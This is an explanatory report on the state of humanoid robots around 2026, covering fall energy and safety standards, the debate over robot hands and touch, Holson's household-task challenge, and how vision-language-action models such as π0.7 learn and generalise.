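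The best humanoids can now outrun people over prepared ground, so Hurst's contrast between looking like a person and moving like one no longer applies to that kind of running, as it did a year and a half earlier. It still applies to movement that involves unexpected contact, such as carrying a load that shifts, pushing a heavy door or stepping off a kerb that the robot did not detect. Hurst considered contact with the physical world the greatest difficulty. Running also involves contact, but mostly the simple contact of a foot with firm ground, repeated thousands of times.

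Repetition makes running easier to learn. If one step lands badly, the next can correct it, whereas many errors in useful work, such as breaking a glass or forcing a part into the wrong slot, are permanent. Simulators also model a stiff foot on a hard floor much better than cloth or a tangle of cables. And a computer can score running automatically by checking only the robot's speed and whether it is still upright.

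A running policy may have no way to represent a useful task such as lifting a box. If its inputs are joint angles, body tilt and a desired speed, it has no information about a box in front of the robot. It may control the arms, but training rewards their movements only for helping with balance and style. A robot that races autonomously has another program that detects the course and chooses a direction, but that program does not enable it to pick anything up. Giving the same robot a warehouse job requires new sensing, new training and usually a new policy.

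Carrying a load also requires a kind of balance that a half marathon doesn't test. Agility's latest robot, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and can lift 22.7 kg. If it holds a full load 40 cm in front of its ankles, it has to shift its own centre of mass back by about 7 cm to keep the combined centre of mass over its feet. If the load slips, the robot is suddenly 7 cm off balance, roughly as if someone had shoved it backward at 0.23 m/s. It can recover, but its arms and legs need to respond together within a fraction of a second.

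E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which built the fast-running robot Tiangong Ultra, told Beijing Daily that the next priority is to turn running fast into working steadily. Reuters reports that experts think the skills shown in the robot half marathon do not transfer to industrial work, which needs manual dexterity and perception of real surroundings. TechRepublic's *China’s Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* is more positive. It says the race tests balance, endurance, cooling and control in a way that people can compare from year to year, but leaves open how reliable the robots are and how well they handle objects.

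Reliability matters even for walking. A robot that falls on average once every 30,000 steps, and covers a metre with each step, would have about an even chance of running a half marathon without falling. In a job that takes 10,000 steps a shift, the same robot would fall about once every three shifts. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) apply similar arithmetic to movements in general. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts correctly 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. They add that a strong wind can still unbalance an advanced humanoid.

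Tests with random shoves, unmarked steps and slippery patches would measure everyday walking better than a race does, especially if they counted falls per 10,000 steps. The first international standard for legged robots, published in September 2026, is a start. It tests performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles as well as speed, according to Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*.

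### How much energy a fall releases

Brooks considers full-sized walking robots dangerous, partly because of the way they balance, and advises people to stay at least three metres away. When a robot starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs very quickly. If it recovers, the legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs may swing freely with great force and hit anyone nearby. Brooks was once too close to a Digit when it fell, and has not gone near a walking one since.

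Three metres is a reasonable distance to keep from a robot of this size. A robot 1.8 m tall that falls without bending covers nearly two metres of floor, and outstretched arms or a stumbling step add more.

Brooks warns people who have felt safe next to small humanoids against assuming that bigger ones are only a little more dangerous. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), and Brooks concludes that the energy does too. That is too low for a fall, where the energy is mass × g × the height through which the centre of mass drops, because that height also doubles. Fall energy therefore grows as the fourth power of size, so doubling a robot multiplies it by 16. Brooks's figure of eight is correct for a leg that swings at the same speed, because kinetic energy at a given speed depends only on mass. But the essay assumes equal acceleration, which means eight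 times the force acting over twice the distance, and so 16 times the energy.

So Brooks's reasoning understates the danger of scaling a robot up evenly, but real robots are not enlarged copies of one another. The table below uses published heights and masses, and assumes that the centre of mass starts at half the robot's height and falls to the floor. Tiangong Ultra's figures are for the 2025 machine and come from the Beijing Municipal Government. Digit 5's come from a Chinese technology report, 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026).

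| Robot | Height | Mass | Fall energy | Compared with G1 | If G1 were scaled up evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 1.3 m | 35 kg | 220 J | 1 | 1 |
| Tiangong Ultra | 1.8 m | 55 kg | 490 J | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Electric Atlas | 1.9 m | 90 kg | 840 J | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Digit 5 | 1.81 m | 129 kg | 1,150 J | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Tiangong Ultra and Digit 5 are almost the same height, but Digit 5 releases more than twice as much energy when it falls. Digit 5 has to lift loads and is much heavier than Tiangong Ultra, which is light for its height. Scaling laws explain why large robots pose a different hazard from small ones, but a buyer comparing two large robots needs to know their masses.

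The injury a falling robot causes depends not only on the energy of the fall but also on how hard and sharp the robot is, which part of the body it hits and whether it lands with its full weight. An average adult also releases several hundred joules in a fall, and people sometimes fall on each other, but they are softer and usually put out their hands or twist away. A robot could learn to crumple or sit as it falls, which would spread the impact over a longer time.

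A walking robot that loses its balance falls with nearly the same energy even if it has been slowed down. China's national standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. This limit gives a person time to move away and makes a collision gentler, but at that speed Digit 5 has only about 16 joules of kinetic energy, roughly one-seventieth of the energy of its fall. At sprinting speed, a robot's kinetic energy is greater than its fall energy. If the 100-metre champion still weighed about 55 kg, it had about 3,700 joules of kinetic energy at its average speed, more than seven times its fall energy.

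### Work cells, sitting down and an unfinished standard

An emergency stop on a conventional robot arm can simply cut the power, since the arm is bolted down, but cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall. Digit therefore uses a category 1 stop, described in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The motors keep their power until the robot has slowed to a stable stop, and then the power goes off. This works when a person presses the button and the robot is still in control of itself, but not if the battery or a leg motor fails in mid-stride.

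For years, Agility used physical barriers to keep people away from earlier Digits, as is done with many industrial robots. The commenter who replied to Brooks in autumn 2025 pointed out that robotics generally accepts separate work cells, so humanoids needed no special treatment from regulators in the short term. The commenter also called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting "a conservative timeline". Brooks answered that every future timeline seems conservative until it proves otherwise.

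Keeping robots in work cells makes sense for safety, but it removes much of the reason for giving them legs and a human-sized body, which was that they could share places built for people. Agility accepts this. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a warehouse could not use 150 robots if each one needed its own plexiglass walls, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

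Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, about a year into that plan, and says it built the robot to work near people without barriers. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to look for people, then moves aside, stops or sits down, depending on where they are. It also warns people with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

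A robot can reduce the danger of a fall by sitting or kneeling when a person comes near. Halving the height of its centre of mass halves the fall energy, and a seated or kneeling robot also rests on a larger area of floor. But the robot must detect the person early enough and have enough power and balance to sit down. If it trips just as somebody steps out from behind a shelf, it may not have the time or control to do so. Digit 5's new legs look more human than the backward-bending legs of earlier versions, but its safety depends mainly on detecting people and reacting to them.

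Agility's fleet has worked for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. Earlier Digit robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are good evidence about wear and breakdowns but much weaker evidence about safety near people. Legged robots remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar wheeled machines, according to the same article.

Independent certification would be stronger evidence than a manufacturer's description, but the main standard for it is still being drafted. Existing standards cover driverless trucks, fixed industrial robots and robots outside industry, but not industrial machines that have to balance. MTA gives this gap as the reason for proposing the new standard, ISO 25785-1. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it had reached stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on a draft, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for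 dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A wider vote and any final changes come after that. In October 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) predicted that humanoids would leave their cages within 18 months and described the safety rules as nowhere near ready.

The draft standard applies to any industrial robot that could become unstable without power, so it also covers four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. A robot with a humanlike upper body on a stable wheeled base would not be covered. Agility, which helped propose the standard, avoided the word "humanoid" because it can be vague. A machine's need to balance matters more for safety than its resemblance to a person.

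The standard also covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even a certified Digit would not be approved to work in a home, where it might meet children, pets and clutter. The standard leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Part 1 deals only with the robot itself, and a later part will deal with how companies install and use it.

Brooks thinks regulators will not certify humanoids to share space with people until someone invents a much safer kind of two-legged walker. Agility is counting on sensors and careful behaviour to make the present kind safe enough, at least in factories. Agility could be right about trained workers in marked aisles even if Brooks is right about care work. A frail person might lean on a care robot for support, so the robot could not protect that person by backing away or sitting down.

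## Hands and the sense of touch

A robot has to do most of its work with its hands. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids had trouble hammering nails at the same World Humanoid Robot Games where Tiangong Ultra beat Usain Bolt's record. The rules allowed for this difference between running and manual work. According to Gizmodo, robots had to run their races autonomously, but teams could steer them by remote control in the practical events for half the credit.

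A robot that can grasp but not walk can still work at a bench or roll between benches, but without the ability to grasp, even a robot that walks well can do little more than carry a camera or a strapped-on load.

### Grippers, suction cups and jointed fingers

The usual robot hand has two stiff fingers that move together and apart. Engineers developed this parallel-jaw gripper in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant design. The German company Schunk alone sells more than 1,000 varieties. The grippers that his company Rethink Robotics sold in the 2010s differed from the ones Brooks used at Stanford in the 1970s mainly in having a built-in camera.

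The other common device is the suction cup. Compressed air flowing through a nozzle draws air out of the cup, and the surrounding atmosphere presses the object against it. With a pressure difference of half an atmosphere, a cup 5 cm across can hold about 98 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg box. According to Brooks, suction suits parcels so well that soft shipping bags and suction grippers have developed together. But a suction cup needs a fairly smooth, airtight surface. It also cannot squeeze a trigger or turn a screwdriver in its grip, and a two-finger gripper has trouble with those actions too.

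A hand with jointed fingers could in principle do all of this, and laboratories have built many such hands. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet made jointed fingers with enough toughness, force and working life for real industrial use.

Some simple physics shows why force is a problem. If two fingers each press on an object of mass m with force N, friction can hold the object up only if:

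2μN ≥ mg

Here mg is the object's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. For a half-kilogram jar with μ at 0.5, each finger has to press with about 5 newtons. If the jar is soapy and μ falls to 0.1, each finger needs about 25 newtons. With the fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle, the knuckle has to supply about 2 newton-metres of turning force. A cable that pulls on the joint 1 cm from its axis would need a tension of about 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg suitcase.

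A motor small enough to fit inside a finger needs high gearing to produce a strong force, which makes the finger rigid and easy to damage in a knock. Many designers therefore put the motors in the forearm and run cables to the joints, much as tendons run through a person's wrist, but the cables stretch and wear. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson recalls working in 2008 on a robot whose hand had 22 degrees of freedom, the same number as the hand of Tesla's Optimus. The hand was very hard to control, and its cables were very hard to keep at the right tension. Holson ended up using the robot's other hand, a big two-finger gripper, for most remote-controlled tasks.

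Durability matters in a robot hand because the hand moves so often. A hand that closes once every five seconds around the clock makes more than six million grasps a year, and each grasp bends the cables and loads the joints.

### Brooks's argument about touch

A robot with better fingers would still need a control policy that could use them. At the time of Brooks's essay, Figure planned to teach its humanoids new skills from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had workers wear five cameras, mounted on a helmet and backpack, to record tasks such as folding a T-shirt. Both companies were betting that enough video of human hands would teach a robot dexterity.

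Brooks argues that this plan misreads how machine learning succeeded elsewhere. Networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and produce language from huge numbers of examples, with few hand-written rules. But in each case, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that suited the problem.

For speech, software typically samples the sound about 16,000 times a second, cuts it into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineering, which had already established how much of a voice a listener needs. For images, software arranges the camera's numbers in a grid that keeps neighbouring points together. A convolutional network then applies the same small filters across the whole grid, so it recognises a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima, who pioneered this design, took the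 idea from research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For language, a program divides text into fragments called tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, and gives each token a long list of numbers that reflects how people use it. In GPT-3, an early large language model, each list had 12,288 numbers.

People developed sound recording, photography and writing to convey sounds, images and words across distance and time. Brooks points out that touch has no such history, and there is no established way to record what a fingertip feels and replay it on another hand. A video of hands shows their movement but not the pressure, slip and vibration that guided it. Brooks therefore expects networks trained on such video to fail at dexterity, however much they are given.

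Brooks adds that these networks may be learning the wrong kind of thing. A policy reacts to each moment's readings, whereas people often seem to follow a series of steps and use touch to decide when to start the next step or do something different.

The human hand gathers a great deal of information that video lacks. *Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984) reports 17,000 tactile units in the hand's hairless skin, each consisting of a nerve fibre and its sensitive endings. According to Brooks, each fingertip has about 1,000 of them. Between them, the four types of unit respond to steady pressure, skin stretch, small slips of a held object and fast vibration. Those most sensitive to vibration respond at up to about 400 cycles a second, for example when a held tool touches something hard. Ordinary video, at 30 frames a second, cannot follow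 anything faster than 15 cycles a second.

People cannot see exactly how slippery a surface such as a soapy jar is, but they use touch to start correcting their grip about a tenth of a second after contact. They normally squeeze only 10 to 40% harder than the minimum needed to prevent a slip. A robot that cannot sense friction has to squeeze hard enough for the worst case, which does no harm to a jar but would crush a ripe peach.

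### What people can do with numb fingers

Brooks cites two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

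She did light it, though, and the demonstration involved only one person and one task. A controlled experiment had a similar result. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of one hand in 11 people. All of them could still pick up metal pegs 6 mm thick and place them in holes half a millimetre wider, but they took markedly longer and pressed with different forces. Six of them also received salt-water injections, which did not have the same effect.

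The participants made up for some of the loss by watching their hands. In the first experiment, the five participants' eyes normally moved towards the next target about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand as they placed pegs. When their fingers were numb, this lead shrank to 73 milliseconds. They also kept their eyes closer to the hand when it was empty, which Ung and colleagues had not expected.

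Numbing the fingers has less effect on simple lifting. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* reports that people with numbed fingers lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it and with about the same grip force as before. The paper suggests this was because they still had some feeling elsewhere in the hand and forearm. People who lose more sensation have wider problems. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) studied three people with permanent loss of sensation throughout the arm, and all three had difficulty with everyday manual tasks.

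These studies support the view that touch makes hands fast and precise, but they also show that sight can partly replace touch when the hand is in view. The results apply imperfectly to robots, because a person with numb fingertips can still sense force through the muscles, which many robots cannot do. But that person also learned every skill with touch before suddenly losing it. One commenter on Brooks's essay argued that a machine could learn the same tasks from different inputs from the start.

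### Holson's tasks and the robots that did them

In September 2025 Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, proposed a practical test for humanoid robots, a "humanoid Olympics" of 15 household tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson had seen four limits in robots that learn by copying a remote operator: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only about 1 to 3 cm. Holson meant most of the tasks to be impossible within those limits.

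To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could have wheels and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

Holson expected the gold tasks to take much longer than they did. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI for robots, published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, which describes how its robots completed most of the tasks on the list. The table shows the standings when Holson announced a harder second round, which was out by spring 2026.

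| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, with an easier start |
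| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without a tool: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

That makes ten tasks for Physical Intelligence. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11, apparently counting an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool. The company does not count the orange, because the rules prohibited tools. Its robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted a person to drop the keys into the robot's hand. Holson later listed a one-handed version of the key task as still open.

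The robots were unreliable. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task, though one success was enough for a winning video. If a robot used the whole time allowance and succeeded 52% of the time, it would finish one task while a person finished about 19. Physical Intelligence says it did not try to maximise the success rate and collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks. In November 2025, the company had reported that letting robots practise could cut their failures by at least half on other jobs, including laundry folding, so 52% was probably not the limit of the method.

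Earlier training on other tasks made a large difference. Physical Intelligence also gave the same task training to a model that could process images and text but had not previously been trained to control robots. It never completed a task, and got 9% of the way through on average.

Despite the competition's name, the machines were not humanoids under most definitions. Physical Intelligence used arms with grippers instead of five-fingered hands, mounted on a fixed base for some tasks and a mobile base for others. Only the three door tasks require a robot to travel. The robots turned a sock inside out without legs or fingers, but the gripper kept them from doing two of the gold tasks because it was too wide for a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided. A slimmer or more finger-like hand might have helped with both, so the results do not show that grippers can do everything.

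### Seeing force instead of feeling it

Scientific American quotes Holson as having "wildly underestimated" robots with only cameras and simple grippers. Holson thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, but learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots had none. Their wrist cameras are close to the fingers and record the knife bending and the bread squashing when a knife presses on bread. The rubber on the fingers also gives way, by an amount that depends on the force.

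The method works best when something soft is in view. If a rubber fingertip gives by 1 mm for every 2 newtons, and the camera can detect a movement of 0.25 mm, the robot can distinguish forces 0.5 newtons apart. If the contact is 25 times stiffer, the robot can only distinguish forces 12.5 newtons apart with the same camera. The contact between a metal key and a metal lock is very stiff, but the key can tilt in the rubber fingers, which is presumably part of why the robots succeeded.

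This weakens Brooks's case considerably. Brooks told one reader that the essay was not about speed and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks", and told another that ordinary cameras alone would not be enough. Within three months, robots that relied on ordinary cameras had learned several tasks that Holson, who shared many of Brooks's doubts, had chosen because they seemed to need touch. Images, which engineers already know how to record and prepare, can give a network some information about force.

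Brooks's specific criticism of Figure and Tesla holds up better, because Physical Intelligence's examples for these tasks came from people operating the robots by remote control, not from videos of human hands. These recordings include the commands that worked on that particular robot body. For instance, if an operator tells a gripper to close further than the object allows, the difference between the commanded and actual positions helps determine how hard it squeezes. A video of a person's hand has no equivalent record. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg objects similarly that pictures of people doing things do not show their detailed motions and are hard to convert into three dimensions.

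Robots that rely on cameras still have trouble when they reach into places they cannot see. Brooks gives the example of feeling around in the inside pocket of a bag, recognising the objects there and pulling out the right one. Scientific American describes a similar search for one shirt in a packed gym bag. A wrist camera in the bag would mostly record dark cloth. A robot could empty the bag onto a table and look, but that takes longer and changes the job. Brooks objects that humanoids are supposed to take over jobs without such changes.

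Speed and sudden forces are also difficult. A hammer blow lasts only a few milliseconds, less than the time between two frames of ordinary video. People cannot react that fast either, so they set their grip in advance and use what they feel to adjust the next blow. The second round of Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* included hammering a nail flush with the wood. Other new tasks were separating an egg yolk using the shell, sorting a hand of poker cards while holding them, and turning to page 67 of a paperback. These require a robot to control small forces or slide one thin object against another, often with its fingers blocking the view.

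Scientific American reports that after the first round, Holson now expects home robots to take at least six years to arrive, down from at least 15. But he warned that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

### Hands with touch sensors

Figure has since added touch to its hands. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter from early 2026, quotes the company's description of a four-minute autonomous task with 61 actions, using touch sensors and cameras in the palms. The newsletter does not isolate the touch sensors' contribution. But Figure had seemed to be betting on ordinary video of people a few months earlier, so the change supports Brooks's view that such video would not be enough.

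Researchers are also looking for ways to record touch along with movement. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand. When the wearer moves a finger, the robot finger moves too. Sensors on the robot hand record what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. The resulting data pairs a person's movements with touch readings from the hand that will later do the task, but it still lacks most of what human skin can feel.

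Touch sensors are delicate and expensive, and Holson told Scientific American that they are far behind cameras. One promising design uses a camera inside the fingertip that films the soft skin from behind as it deforms. Holson mentions Meta's work on such sensors. With its own light, the sensor could work inside a dark bag, and because it produces images, engineers could use much of what they already know about preparing images for a network. That would partly answer Brooks's objection that touch has no recording technology of its own, although the camera would need to be fast to capture fast vibration.

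The mechanics of fingers have also improved. In October 2026, DeGeurin reported in *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’* that engineers at ETH Zurich had bought a five-fingered humanoid hand with 20 powered joints and taught it to walk on its fingertips. The hand weighs 1.8 pounds (about 0.8 kg), including the battery, motion sensors and small computer on its back. It can cross 14 kinds of terrain and press computer keys with one finger while balancing on the others. An off-the-shelf hand that can carry its own weight is tougher than Brooks's account of jointed fingers might suggest, but the experiment does not show that it could survive millions of grasps in a factory.

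### Towels

Towel folding is the manual task that robots have come closest to doing as a job. Holson explains that it suits them because towels need little force and a robot can handle them by opening and closing a gripper. A camera can see whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre or two does not matter. Cloth bunches up in more ways than earlier hand-written programs could handle, but a network can learn to deal with them from examples.

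By December 2026, according to DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels*, a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics had worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap with its pincers and folding them. Gobano reports a success rate of 99.5% and says the robot can recognise and correct its own mistakes. It folded at 68% of a human worker's rate, so it did about 12 hours of human work in its shift.

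Gobano built its robot for this one purpose. LG and Weave Robotics also sell humanoids that do laundry, but DeGeurin describes them as products for early adopters. Neo, a home robot that attempts laundry and other chores, may be controlled remotely by a person in a virtual-reality headset.

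## Learning skills that carry over to new tasks

Gobano's robot can fold towels for 18 hours, but it would need new training to load a dishwasher, even if its pincers can already hold a plate. Physical Intelligence's robots washed a pan, turned a sock inside out and made a sandwich with similar arms and grippers. The training data was the main thing that changed between tasks, so generality depends mostly on the policy.

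### From camera images to movements

The most advanced robot systems run on vision-language-action models that learn from human demonstrations, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these models, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. The model, also called π0.7, has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Roughly 4 billion of them belong to a network taken from Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from images and text what a word such as "peeler" refers to. Most of the rest form a smaller network, called the action expert, that produces the robot's movements.

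The model works in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including a view from each wrist and a few frames from the preceding seconds. The model also receives the robot's joint positions and a written instruction.
2. The larger network converts all of this into lists of numbers that represent the scene and the instruction.
3. The action expert uses those numbers to produce a sequence of 50 small movements.
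4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and the model then produces a new sequence from fresh images.

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots make 50 movements a second, so the model updates its plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. That is fast enough to follow a sliding towel, but too slow to balance a humanoid, whose lean can double in 0.2 seconds. A legged robot that uses such a model needs a separate, faster policy to stay upright.

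To train the model, engineers adjust its parameters to maximise the average, over all the recordings, of:

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the movement in a recording, o is what the robot had sensed up to that point, and C is the instruction with any other context. π(a | o, C) is the probability that the policy π gives to that movement. Training raises this probability, so in a similar scene the robot tends to move as the demonstrator did. The formula contains no reward for finishing the task, so the robot succeeds only to the extent that copying the demonstrator leads to success.

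Copying demonstrations is hard because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements hits the cup. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them, in five rounds, into one complete movement that resembles some of the demonstrations.

Long tasks need more than this loop. In π0.7, a separate network can split an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller ones such as "open the fridge door". Another can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture can show where to grip the handle, which the words "open the fridge door" leave out.

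### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

Most demonstrations come from people who operate a robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that an operator typically performs a task hundreds of times before engineers train a model on the recordings. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's commands. At 50 commands a second, a two-minute demonstration contains 6,000 pairs, and 300 demonstrations of that length take ten hours to record.

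A policy that learns only from good demonstrations sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes. The operators rarely dropped anything, so the recordings seldom show what to do after a drop. Once the robot makes a small mistake, it is in a situation it has never seen, where another mistake is more likely. Ai and colleagues therefore also trained on failed attempts, runs by earlier models and moments when a person stepped in to correct the robot. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, they prompt the model for quality 5 and no mistakes.

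Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry-folding recordings, each with and without the labels. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but adding them without labels could make it worse.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. It takes much less data than training from scratch, as the Toyota Research Institute found in *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2025). Engineers can also reward the robot for succeeding as it practises, which adds an incentive that copying alone lacks. But a customer with twenty jobs may need twenty rounds of training.

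Earlier vision-language-action models often needed fine-tuning even for tasks in their original training data. π0.7 made espresso, built boxes and folded laundry without fine-tuning, and did about as well as models that Physical Intelligence had specialised for each job. But π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of those specialised models, and it did clearly worse when Ai and colleagues left the recordings out. Some of its skill therefore came from earlier fine-tuning, though customers still benefit from getting one model instead of several.

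### Four levels of generalisation

A robot that has learned a task may have to repeat it with the object in a new position, with a new object or in a new room, or it may have to do a new task altogether. Claims about "generalisation" often leave out which of these changed.

A change in an object's position is usually the easiest for a robot to handle. A robot that replays a recorded movement misses a cup that someone has moved by 5 cm, but a vision-language-action model receives new images several times a second and can correct its reach. Larger changes in position remain difficult. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's results for a July 2026 model that controlled the humanoid Apollo. The model scored 76.3% at picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Bending down probably explains some of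 that drop, because it changes the robot's balance as well as its reach.

Robots have advanced further in recognising new objects than in handling them. Physical Intelligence's earlier models could already follow plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon". Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 was much better than those models at following unusual ones, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate. But a robot can recognise an object without knowing how to hold it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulation test on the RoboColiseum platform in which a general-purpose AI model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. The model lifted the pot properly only after the testers told it to hold the handles.

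New rooms change the lighting, furniture and clutter all at once. For *π0.5* (2025), Kevin Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence recorded mobile robots in about 100 homes. As they added homes to the training data, the model improved in homes it had never seen, eventually doing nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill, and it followed far more of them than earlier models did. This measure counts each instruction separately. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete a sequence of five only about 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

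New tasks are the hardest. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training, but its success rate falls to 60 to 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot body that had never done them. The successes include short tasks such as scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan.

A robot can also seem to understand an instruction when it is only repeating what people usually do in that scene. To test for this, Ai and colleagues reversed a familiar task. The training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they instructed the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models often still sorted them the usual way. π0.7 did much better, although for another reversed task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, it depended on the generated pictures of the next stage.

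### The sweet potato and the air fryer

π0.7's best-known result is an attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The MIT Technology Review article reports that the robot nearly loaded the potato, a task it had not been trained on, and that Physical Intelligence later found small amounts of relevant training data that may explain the result (Newsroom America).

Ai and colleagues' own account was already more cautious than the popular one. They write that simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. Instead, a person talked the robot through it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team had no robot recordings of the task, but its videos of people and datasets from elsewhere included similar appliances.

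In the coached runs, the person supplied the plan and the model supplied the movements. This was less than full autonomy but still an advance, since earlier models did very poorly with the same kind of coaching. The team then used the coaching instructions to train a planning network to replace the coach. On five tasks it did roughly as well as the human coach, and nobody had to record new movements. Teaching a robot by talking to it would take much less work than operating it by remote control hundreds of times.

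Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be certain which tasks are new to the model. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills. That is a good answer for a customer who only wants the potato cooked, but it is less reassuring for anyone predicting how the robot will do at an unfamiliar job, because the result may depend on how closely that job resembles something in the data. Researchers could test this by removing every recording of a similar appliance, retraining the model and repeating the test, but retraining a large model for each such question is expensive.

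In a related experiment, Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 twice, once without the 20% of its robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks and once without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one trained without the most varied data did much worse on new short tasks. Evidently, the variety of the data matters for new tasks, not just the number of hours.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

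Google DeepMind announced its latest model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The model ran Apptronik's Apollo 2, a humanoid, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and packed them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

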